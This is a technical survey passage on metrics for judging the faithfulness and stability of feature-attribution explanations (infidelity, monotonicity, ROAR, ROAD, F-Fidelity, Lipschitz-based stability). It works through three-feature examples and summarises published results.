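Papers need to report the size of the feature sets and the number of sets they used. *VARSHAP* (2025), for instance, used 100 draws of six features. Even twenty features have 38,760 possible sets of six, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

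With $n = 1$ the metric becomes the *faithfulness estimate*, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used to compare LIME and SHAP with a network of their own design:

$$\mathrm{FE}(\phi) = \operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\, s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The test restores each feature to its original value before removing the next, so two features are never missing at once. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes the AIX360 software toolkit, defines the metric as minus the correlation between the scores and the probabilities that remain after each removal, which gives the same result.

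Correlation is less strict than squared error. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it, and when all sets have the same size, neither does adding a constant to every score. In the example, (4, 2, 2), (4, 1, 1), (40, 10, 10) and (4, 3.9, 3.9) all have a correlation of 1, both for single features and for pairs, while the poor attribution has −0.87. When the effects are more varied, correlation also depends on the relative spacing of the scores. If three independent features contribute 10, 2 and 1 points, the scores (3, 2, 1) have the right order but a correlation of 0.91.

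Infidelity penalises all of these errors. Over the seven sets, (40, 10, 10) has an infidelity of about 1,219, against 4/7 for the same scores divided by ten. Penalising scale is fair if a reader will take the scores as points gained or lost, but unfair to methods such as Grad-CAM, whose values have no natural unit. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) therefore multiplies each attribution by the best-fitting constant before computing infidelity. In the example, (40, 10, 10) and (4, 1, 1) then both get 0.38, while (4, 2, 2) gets 0.68. Yeh and colleagues chose squared error partly because it is easier to optimise than correlation, which matters for a result discussed below.

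*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) takes the absolute value of each change in the output but keeps the sign of the attribution, so a correct attribution can get a low correlation. Suppose three features contribute 4, 2 and −3 points and the attribution is exactly (4, 2, −3). The correlation is 1 if the output changes keep their signs, but 0.28 if they are replaced by their absolute values.

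### Monotonicity

At least three metrics share the name *monotonicity*. The version in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* starts from the reference input and restores the features with positive scores, from least to most important. The probability of the class should rise at every step. This is a weak test. In the example, the model's score never falls when a feature is restored, so every order passes, including the one from (1, 2, 3).

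Liu and colleagues restore the most important features first and look at the gains, which should shrink along the way. If $\delta_i$ is the gain from the $i$-th restored feature out of $d$, the metric they describe in words is the share of steps at which the gain shrinks:

$$\mathrm{Mon} = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\delta_i| \ge |\delta_{i+1}|\,\big]$$

The formula printed in their paper reverses the inequality in the verbal definition, which can change the score. With 0 as the reference value, the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ produces gains of 4, 0 and 2, so one of its two steps passes and it scores ½ under either version. The reverse order produces gains of 0, 2 and 4, so it scores 0 under the verbal definition and a perfect 1 under the formula. The verbal definition is the sensible one, but even it gives the good ranking only ½, because $x_2$ adds nothing until $x_3$ is also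 included.

In Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, monotonicity is a rank correlation. It compares the absolute scores with the error one would expect in the prediction if the feature's value were unknown:

$$\mathrm{Mon} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(|\phi_i|,\; \mathbb{E}_{X_i}[\ell(s(x),\, s(x_{i \leftarrow X_i}))]\big)$$

The expectation is over possible values $X_i$ of the feature, and $\ell$ is a measure of error. This version is close to the faithfulness estimate, but it ignores the signs of the scores and the spacing between them, as well as their scale.

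### Completeness as a test

Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the reference. It is sensitivity-n with $n$ equal to the number of features, which corresponds to the bottom set in the table. Some evaluations use the gap between the two quantities as a metric. A catalogue of metrics by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, mentions a softer version that measures this gap relative to the change in output. By that measure, occlusion's total of 8 would be a third too high.

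This test is close to useless for ranking methods. Methods such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness by construction, so, as Sarpong and Commey put it, they "pass trivially" and the test penalises the rest. Passing also requires no knowledge of the model. For example, multiplying the occlusion scores by ¾ gives (3, 1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 6, but now none of the scores matches the change in output when its feature is removed.

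*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that completeness guarantees little in practice. It considers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are complete and that treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features. For sufficiently rich classes of models, these methods' attributions don't guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at finding spurious features or working out which change to the input would alter the decision.

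Completeness is useful for debugging. Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a finite number of steps, and a gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from the baseline suggests that there were too few steps. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, although designed to be complete, is not complete in networks that multiply features together.

### Each set of perturbations has its own best attribution

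The reversal in the worked example is an instance of a general result. Yeh and colleagues derived the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for any given distribution of perturbations. Their formula simplifies to

$$\phi^{*} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(s(x) - s(x - I))\big]$$

provided that the perturbations vary enough for the matrix to have an inverse. This is ordinary linear regression without a constant term, with the perturbations as inputs and the drops in score as the quantity to predict. Changing the perturbations changes the data for the regression, and so the solution. The same model and the same input give five different answers:

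| What the test removes | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time | (4, 2, 2) |
| Two features at a time | (5, 1, 1) |
| Every non-empty set equally often | (4.25, 1.25, 1.25) |
| Sets with Shapley weights | (4, 1, 1) |
| All three at once | any scores that add up to 6 |

The scores in the second row, (5, 1, 1), exactly predict the effect of removing each pair of features but overstate the effect of removing $x_1$ alone by 1. The paper proves that the match between perturbation and method holds for any model in three cases: occlusion does best when single features are removed, the gradient when single features are changed slightly, and Shapley values when sets of features are removed and weighted with Shapley weights. Those weights depend on the size of the set, and the weight on removing all the features is infinite, which forces the scores to be complete.

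The experimental results match the theory. Yeh and colleagues built an attribution method that minimises infidelity when the test removes random squares from an image. On handwritten digits, its infidelity under that test was 0.46, compared with 1.20 for Kernel SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients, which they write was to be expected. When they switched to SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

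Rankings based on removal show the same pattern, so squared error is not the cause. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) applied attribution methods to a neural network that predicted life expectancy from country data, then perturbed the features that each method rated least important. If a method is good, this should barely change the prediction.

- When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best.
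- When they added Gaussian noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model on one set of perturbations, its worst error on some other set is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear model. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error.

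### When is the match a bias?

A match between metric and method is harmless if the perturbations fit the question the reader wants answered. Ancona and colleagues give the example of capital that grows as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient ranks the second investment first, while the contributions, 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, rank the first investment first. A noise test favours the gradient, which is what someone needs when deciding where to put the next dollar. A removal test favours the contributions, which show where the existing capital came from.

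In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues, attributions helped people more when they were optimised for a perturbation that matched the question people had to answer. The researchers trained two classifiers on pictures that were half photo and half caption, so that one relied on the photo and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then used the attributions to judge which half a model relied on. They were right 88% of the time with an attribution optimised for removing one half or the other, but only 53% of the time with Integrated Gradients, which is barely better than chance. However, the researchers knew the question in advance, and few users of a general-purpose method do.

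The match between metric and method becomes a bias when a paper presents the result as faithfulness in general. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 data sets, with the faithfulness estimate as one of the metrics. Feature ablation is another name for occlusion of single features. If it uses the same reference value and model score as the metric, the drops that the metric measures are the attributions themselves, so the correlation is 1 for any model. A high score for ablation would then be no evidence of how well it handles interactions. For interactions, Liu and colleagues recommend infidelity over single-feature tests.

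Circularity can be harder to spot in practice. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this always selects the list that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation with Shapley-weighted sets, so an auditor who used that metric could never prefer a different list. The audit would be sound only if there were independent grounds for interpreting "principal reasons" as shares of the difference in model output between the rejected and approved applicants. An applicant who wants to know which single change would help most is asking about a different set of perturbations.

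## What if removal creates inputs the model never saw?

All the metrics above run the model on altered inputs, and many of these are *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning they are unlike the data the model was trained on. A photo with grey squares scattered over it is one example. If the score falls on such a photo, we can't tell from the drop alone whether the removed pixels supported the prediction or the altered photo is just too different from the training data.

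Suppose again that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1, while $x_1$ varies freely. The three models below then give the same score on every input that occurs.

| Model | Score at (1, 1, 1) | Drop without $x_1$ | Drop without $x_2$ | Drop without $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $4x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $4x_1 + 7x_2 - 5x_3$ | 6 | 4 | 7 | −5 |

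These models are indistinguishable on ordinary test data but differ under removal tests, which make $x_1$ look most important in the first two models and $x_2$ in the third. All the drops are correct, but those for $x_2$ and $x_3$ come from inputs such as (1, 0, 1), which never occur, so training never corrected the model's scores on them.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in an image classifier in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photos, and the original network failed mainly because they were so unlike the photos it was trained on.

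Comparing each method with random removal only partly corrects for the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because the pattern of removed pixels also matters. Random removal scatters the missing pixels across the image, while Grad-CAM tends to remove one solid region. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* attributes the fall in pixel-flipping curves to both the loss of information and the isolation of pixels.

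### How much the reference value matters

The fill colour also matters. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of a photo. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less from the model than filling all segments with any single colour. The gap grew with the number of segments, since smaller segments are already nearly uniform in colour.

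The choice of filling can also change which attribution method ranks highest. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) ranked three common methods twice, once with filling taken from random training photos and once with plausible content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Filling | Removed first | Ranking, best method first |
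|---|---|---|
| Training photos | Most important | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients |
| Training photos | Least important | Layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | Layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients |

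When the most important features are removed first, changing the filling moves Integrated Gradients from first place to last. Blücher and colleagues then tried 40 setups on 100 ImageNet photos, combining five fillings, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. The setups produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first. A researcher who wanted a particular method to win could look for a setup that favoured it.

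To judge the setups, they remove patches in random order and average the probability that the model still assigns to its original class. A high average suggests the model still works on the altered photos. The choice of filling affected this score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. In the setups with the lowest scores, a random ranking consistently beat established attribution methods, which is a good reason to distrust those setups.

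People cannot judge by eye which altered photos will disrupt a model's predictions. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images still recognised photos that were mostly covered in the mean colour, but a standard ResNet-50 did not. Patches from real photos look natural, yet they lowered the score sharply because they contradicted the rest of the picture.

Diffusion models gave the highest scores in these experiments, and *IBO* (2024) uses one to fill gaps in microscope images of tissue. But if two features always match, as $x_2$ and $x_3$ do in the example above, a perfectly realistic filling puts back what the test removed. The score of Blücher and colleagues has the same weakness, since a filling that restored the original pixels would score highest. Diffusion also takes much more computation than filling with a constant colour.

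Their own solution combines the two orders of removal. The *symmetric relevance gain* is the area under the curve when the least important features go first, minus the area when the most important go first. If the reference value is the same throughout, this equals insertion minus deletion. With straight lines between the points, the good ranking in the three-feature example scores 3.67 − 1.67 = 2, its reverse scores −2, and random orders average 0. A filling that damages every input lowers both areas, so much of its effect cancels out.

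This measure keeps the model fixed and works with fillings that take little compute. Across the 40 setups, it gave only 7 rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. This agreement makes it harder to pick a winner by choosing the setup, though it doesn't prove that the shared ranking is right.

A method can score higher because it removes features in the same way as the metric. In the same experiments, this circularity explained only part of the lead that Shapley values had over layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.35. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the test's own filling, and still scored 0.40 with the least suitable filling.

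Simple reference values are still common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, and describes this as the standard. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to at least report such choices.

### Retraining on the altered data

Most of the other remedies date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers tested them on networks such as ResNet, LSTM and BERT, which are far smaller than today's leading models, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

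Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, to make altered inputs familiar:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a set share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the attributions found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. In the original experiments, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance. The study needed 540 altered data sets, with five networks trained on each.

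ROAR retrains the model after removing pixels, so the network it tests is not the one the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model.

Hooker and colleagues built an artificial example with 16 features, all affected by one shared source of noise. Only four also carry information about the answer, so the worst possible ranking removes the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, as it would under a good ranking. With ROAR, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone. They conclude that ROAR gave the right result and the test without retraining gave the wrong one.

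That is true of the data but not of the model. The example uses a least-squares fit, and working out its weights shows that it also uses the twelve uninformative features, to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative four. Removing them leaves the noise in, so the original model makes mistakes. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise using the remaining features. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on all 16 features, while ROAR showed which features contained information about the answer.

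Redundant features can cause a similar mismatch. If a model relies on one of two interchangeable features, a retrained network can switch to the other, so accuracy won't fall until both are removed. ROAR suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, but it's a poor guide to why a model already in use made a particular prediction.

### Filling gaps so that they are hard to see

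Retraining also lets the new network learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a photo. A good attribution marks the object, and removal leaves a grey patch in its place. The new network can infer the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a poor score.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. A network given only the locations of the pixels an attribution method had selected, without their colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% on complete photos. ROAR therefore cannot separate evidence in the pixels from information encoded in the choice of pixels.

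The paper's remedy, *remove and debias* or ROAD, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are also missing, their values are unknown too, so the computer solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise a filled pixel as an exact average. This works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, with a correlation of 0.89 for direct neighbours in CIFAR-10. Words and the columns of a medical record don't have neighbours that are similar in this way.

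ROAD skips the retraining, so the original model stays fixed. The evidence for skipping it comes from a comparison of eight attribution methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. The table gives the rank correlation between the results of different tests.

| Tests compared | Constant colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most versus least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
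| With versus without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With versus without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the better filling, retraining hardly changed the rankings. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Tests can also agree because they share a bias. A later paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated for a workshop in 2026), found such a bias by smoothing attribution maps before testing them. Smoothing uses neither the model nor the photo, so for a given photo it cannot add information about the model. Yet one type of smoothing improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, and a second type improved it in 74 and 76.

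Some of these gains may be real. Averaging can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information, and it could do the same for a noisy attribution map. The clearer evidence comes from two kinds of random removal, neither of which uses information about the model. On photos of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each image and retrained. Accuracy was 71% after they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% after they removed a single rectangle. A compact shape alone is therefore a large advantage in ROAR. Methods such as Grad-CAM, which produce smooth maps, need a comparison with random regions of similar shape, not just random pixels.

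### Training the model to handle gaps

Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs, so that they are no longer new to it at evaluation. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, suggest adding randomly masked copies of each example to the training data. The masks do not depend on any attribution method, so the same trained model can be used to compare all the methods.

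Whether training with random masks keeps the model fixed depends on when it happens. If a developer trains with masks from the start and then uses that model, every attribution method explains the model in use. If researchers train a masked version of a model already in use, the results describe the new version instead of the original. In both cases, the random masks may still differ from the masks that attribution methods produce, which often cover a whole object.

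Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested whether more robust models give steadier results. Faithfulness metrics often rank attribution methods differently from one image to the next. The study measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The researchers changed the training of ResNet-50 networks in three ways:

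- They added images altered in the same ways as in the metrics.
- They added images with small changes designed to mislead the network.
- They used a loss function that reduces overconfidence by giving less weight to easy examples.

All three changes together raised alpha by an average of 0.083 across eight metrics and five data sets, but the gains were uneven. On photos of cars, altered images and the new loss function raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42 for another. Using all three changes also reduced accuracy on photos of birds from 76.6% to 70.0%, and each extra batch of images adds to the training time.

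Each robust model stays fixed during the comparison, but it is not the model that standard training would have produced. Steadier results are useful because they reduce the number of images a comparison needs. They are not necessarily more faithful, since a metric that gave the same wrong ranking for every image would have an alpha of 1.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original model unchanged and fine-tune a copy on randomly masked inputs. The test then removes no more of an input than the masks did during fine-tuning. For example, if the masks covered at most 10% of an image and an attribution marks 30% as important, the test removes a random third of the marked part. F-Fidelity uses the same copy to test every attribution method, so it needs much less compute than ROAR.

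To check the metric, the researchers needed a set of attributions whose correct order, from best to worst, they knew. They took an existing attribution and replaced growing shares of it with noise, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when it removed the most important features first. A value of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the exact reverse.

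| Data and attribution method | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photos, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photos, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR came close to ranking the noisiest attributions best. Removing the least important features first ranked the attributions correctly in every case in the table, including those where removing the most important first failed. On film reviews, plain removal needed no correction. The problem is therefore more serious for some models and types of data than for others.

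This check is easy to pass, because telling a clean attribution from a noisy one is easier than choosing between two good methods. F-Fidelity also measures the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. If fine-tuning changes which features the copy relies on, an attribution that is correct for the original model may score lower.

### How scores can rise without better explanations

Changing a model's behaviour on masked inputs can change an explanation's score even when the model's users see no difference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two ERASER metrics. They used BERT classifiers and treated the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores as the explanation. On film reviews, they raised comprehensiveness sharply while the predictions and highlighted words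 on ordinary test inputs stayed the same.

| How the highlighted words were chosen | Original comprehensiveness | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After the change, random words scored far higher than any of the real methods had originally.

This is possible because comprehensiveness depends partly on the model's confidence when the highlighted words are missing, which a user may never see. Two models can agree on every complete review and still differ on masked ones, just as the first three models in this section's table agree on all real data but give different drops.

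The size of the gain depends on how far each metric could still improve from the original model's score. The model's average confidence without the highlighted words was 77.7%, so comprehensiveness could rise a lot if that confidence fell towards zero. With only the highlighted words, its confidence was already 85.8%, so sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average.

Hsia and colleagues conclude that these metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks, and they conclude much the same about EVAL-X, which uses a separately trained evaluator. In their view, work to raise a benchmark score should lead to real progress, as it did in image recognition, but a method can score higher on any of these metrics without giving better explanations.

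The experiment changed the model and kept the explanations, but a comparison on a fixed model changes only the explanations. No attribution method can gain an advantage in this way if the model was finished before the comparison began and nobody adapted it to the metric. On the original BERT classifier, LIME scored 0.38 and random words scored 0.01, a difference that still gives some information about the chosen words. The film-review results of Zheng and colleagues also show that plain removal can rank attributions correctly on an ordinary model.

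The reply does not extend to comparisons between models. Identical explanations may get a comprehensiveness of 0.89 on one model and 0.18 on another, even if nobody intended the difference. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s that reacted very differently to the same masked photos simply because their training differed. An auditor who receives both a model and its faithfulness scores from the same company has more reason for caution, since good scores could reflect how the company trained the model to respond to missing words. Repeating the test with several reference values would reveal some of these cases, but not a model whose training covered all of those values.

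## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

Stability metrics measure how far apart several attributions are, whereas faithfulness metrics evaluate one attribution at a time. The attributions can differ because the input changed slightly, because the method drew different random samples, or because the model was retrained. A test on a fixed model covers only the first two causes.

### Small changes to the input

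The *local Lipschitz estimate*, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, is the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input, among all inputs $x'$ within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, and the double bars mean ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Lower values mean more stability, but no single value is ideal, so the estimate is useful only for comparing methods. Finding the maximum requires a search, which can miss the worst case. For categorical data, where a tiny change makes no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only neighbouring examples in the test set.

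One search altered a photo of a bull mastiff so little that the classifier's probability only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient attribution looked completely different.

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and call the result *max-sensitivity*. *Average sensitivity* replaces the maximum with a mean over random small changes:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

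Max-sensitivity does not divide by the distance between inputs, which helps with common neural networks whose slopes jump suddenly. If a slope jumps from 0 to 1, two inputs on either side of the jump have gradients that differ by 1. The Lipschitz ratio is 100 if the inputs are 0.01 apart and 1,000 if they are 0.001 apart, and it grows without limit as they get closer. Max-sensitivity is 1 at both distances. The average change in the explanation describes ordinary noise, while the maximum change matters more if someone might tamper with the input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses an average over Gaussian noise and converts it to a scale on which 1 means no change.

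In the model $s(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, occlusion gives $(4x_1, 2x_2x_3, 2x_2x_3)$ and Shapley values give $(4x_1, x_2x_3, x_2x_3)$. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the occlusion attributions from (4, 2, 2) to (4, 2.2, 2.2) and the Shapley values from (4, 1, 1) to (4, 1.1, 1.1). Dividing the length of each change by 0.1 gives ratios of 2.83 for occlusion and 1.41 for Shapley values, so Shapley values look twice as stable. The table also includes the other metrics and the plain gradient, $(4, 2x_3, 2x_2)$.

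| Metric at (1, 1, 1) | Occlusion | Shapley values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio when only $x_2$ rises by 0.1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, $r = 0.1$ | 4.14 | 4 | 2 |
| Max-sensitivity, $r = 0.1$ | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average sensitivity, noise of 0.01 per feature | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

Occlusion and Shapley values almost tie on the two maxima because both change by 4 points per unit of $x_1$. The gradient does best on the last three metrics, but it measures points per unit of a feature instead of points contributed. In a linear model, the gradient would never change. Dividing every score by ten would also make any method look ten times as stable.

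Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, remove the effect of scale by using percentage changes. Their three metrics share a numerator and differ in what they divide it by:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{H(x) - H(x')}{H(x)}\right\|, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

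$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x) - h(x')\|, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

*Relative input stability* (RIS) compares the change in the attribution with the change in the input, *relative representation stability* (RRS) with the change in a hidden layer, $H$, and *relative output stability* (ROS) with the change in the logits, $h$. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. The fractions inside the bars are computed feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The maximum covers only nearby inputs with the same predicted class.

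When $x_2$ rises by 10%, the scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$ also rise by 10% under both occlusion and Shapley values. The ratio in RIS is therefore 1.41 for both methods, and the apparent advantage of Shapley values disappears. With percentages, however, a pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one whose score rises from 2 to 4, and a score of exactly zero makes the fraction undefined.

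### Why a faithful attribution has to change

Raising $x_2$ to 1.1 raises the model's score from 6 to 6.2. Removing $x_2$ now lowers the score by 2.2 points instead of 2, so an occlusion attribution that stayed at (4, 2, 2) would be wrong. Every metric above would still rate it as more stable than the correct attribution.

In the extreme case, a method that returns the same attribution for every input scores a perfect 0 on all the metrics, because none of them compares the attribution with the model. For example, a method that always returns (4, 1, 1) gives the correct Shapley values at (1, 1, 1). At (1, 0, 1), the product $2x_2x_3$ is zero and the correct values are (4, 0, 0), but the method still credits $x_2$ and $x_3$. Yeh and colleagues conclude that minimising sensitivity alone makes no sense, and that one should ask how far it can be reduced without losing faithfulness.

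Too much instability can still be a sign of error, because an attribution that changes much more than the model does around an input provably has high infidelity somewhere nearby. Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, can reduce both instability and infidelity. On handwritten digits, it lowered the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, it nearly halved max-sensitivity, from 0.93 to 0.48, but infidelity barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.23. The proof that smoothing reduces infidelity assumes that the model changes less than the attribution does, and smoothing works best when the errors at neighbouring inputs partly cancel.

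*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that adding more noise in SmoothGrad guarantees a more stable attribution. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound. With enough noise, the average would be nearly the same for every input, much like the constant attribution.

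The most faithful method can also be the least stable. On ImageNet, the attribution that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity in the comparison (0.04) but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). However, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a newer variant of Integrated Gradients was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method across eleven image networks, with comparable results on faithfulness metrics that use the ranking of the scores and ignore their sizes.

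How stable an explanation should be depends partly on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that uses the object in a photo and, in some photos, background noise as well. Someone debugging the classifier needs the attribution to show the noise, but someone studying the objects may reasonably prefer an attribution that leaves it out. That attribution would be more stable than the model itself but less faithful to it.

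### Comparing only where the model behaves the same

If a small change to a photo turns the prediction from "dog" to "cat", the attribution for the predicted class explains a different prediction and ought to change. Many researchers therefore discard pairs of inputs with different predicted classes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and found neighbouring points with the same predicted class but very different hidden-layer values, some of them typical of the other class. They think an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour differs, so relative representation stability (RRS) divides the change in the explanation by the change in the hidden-layer values. In their comparison of methods on credit, bail and income data, SmoothGrad was the most stable on RRS and relative output stability (ROS), by an average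 of 12.7%.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use the output instead. They count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and the logits for the predicted class are close too:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|, \quad \text{where } |h_y(x) - h_y(x')| \le \delta \text{ and } \|x - x'\| \le \rho$$

Here $h_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. OSR stands for *output similarity-based robustness*, and lower values are better. Random noise rarely produces suitable neighbours. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of at most 0.06 did so 85% of the time. The method therefore trains a small image generator for each input, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photo.

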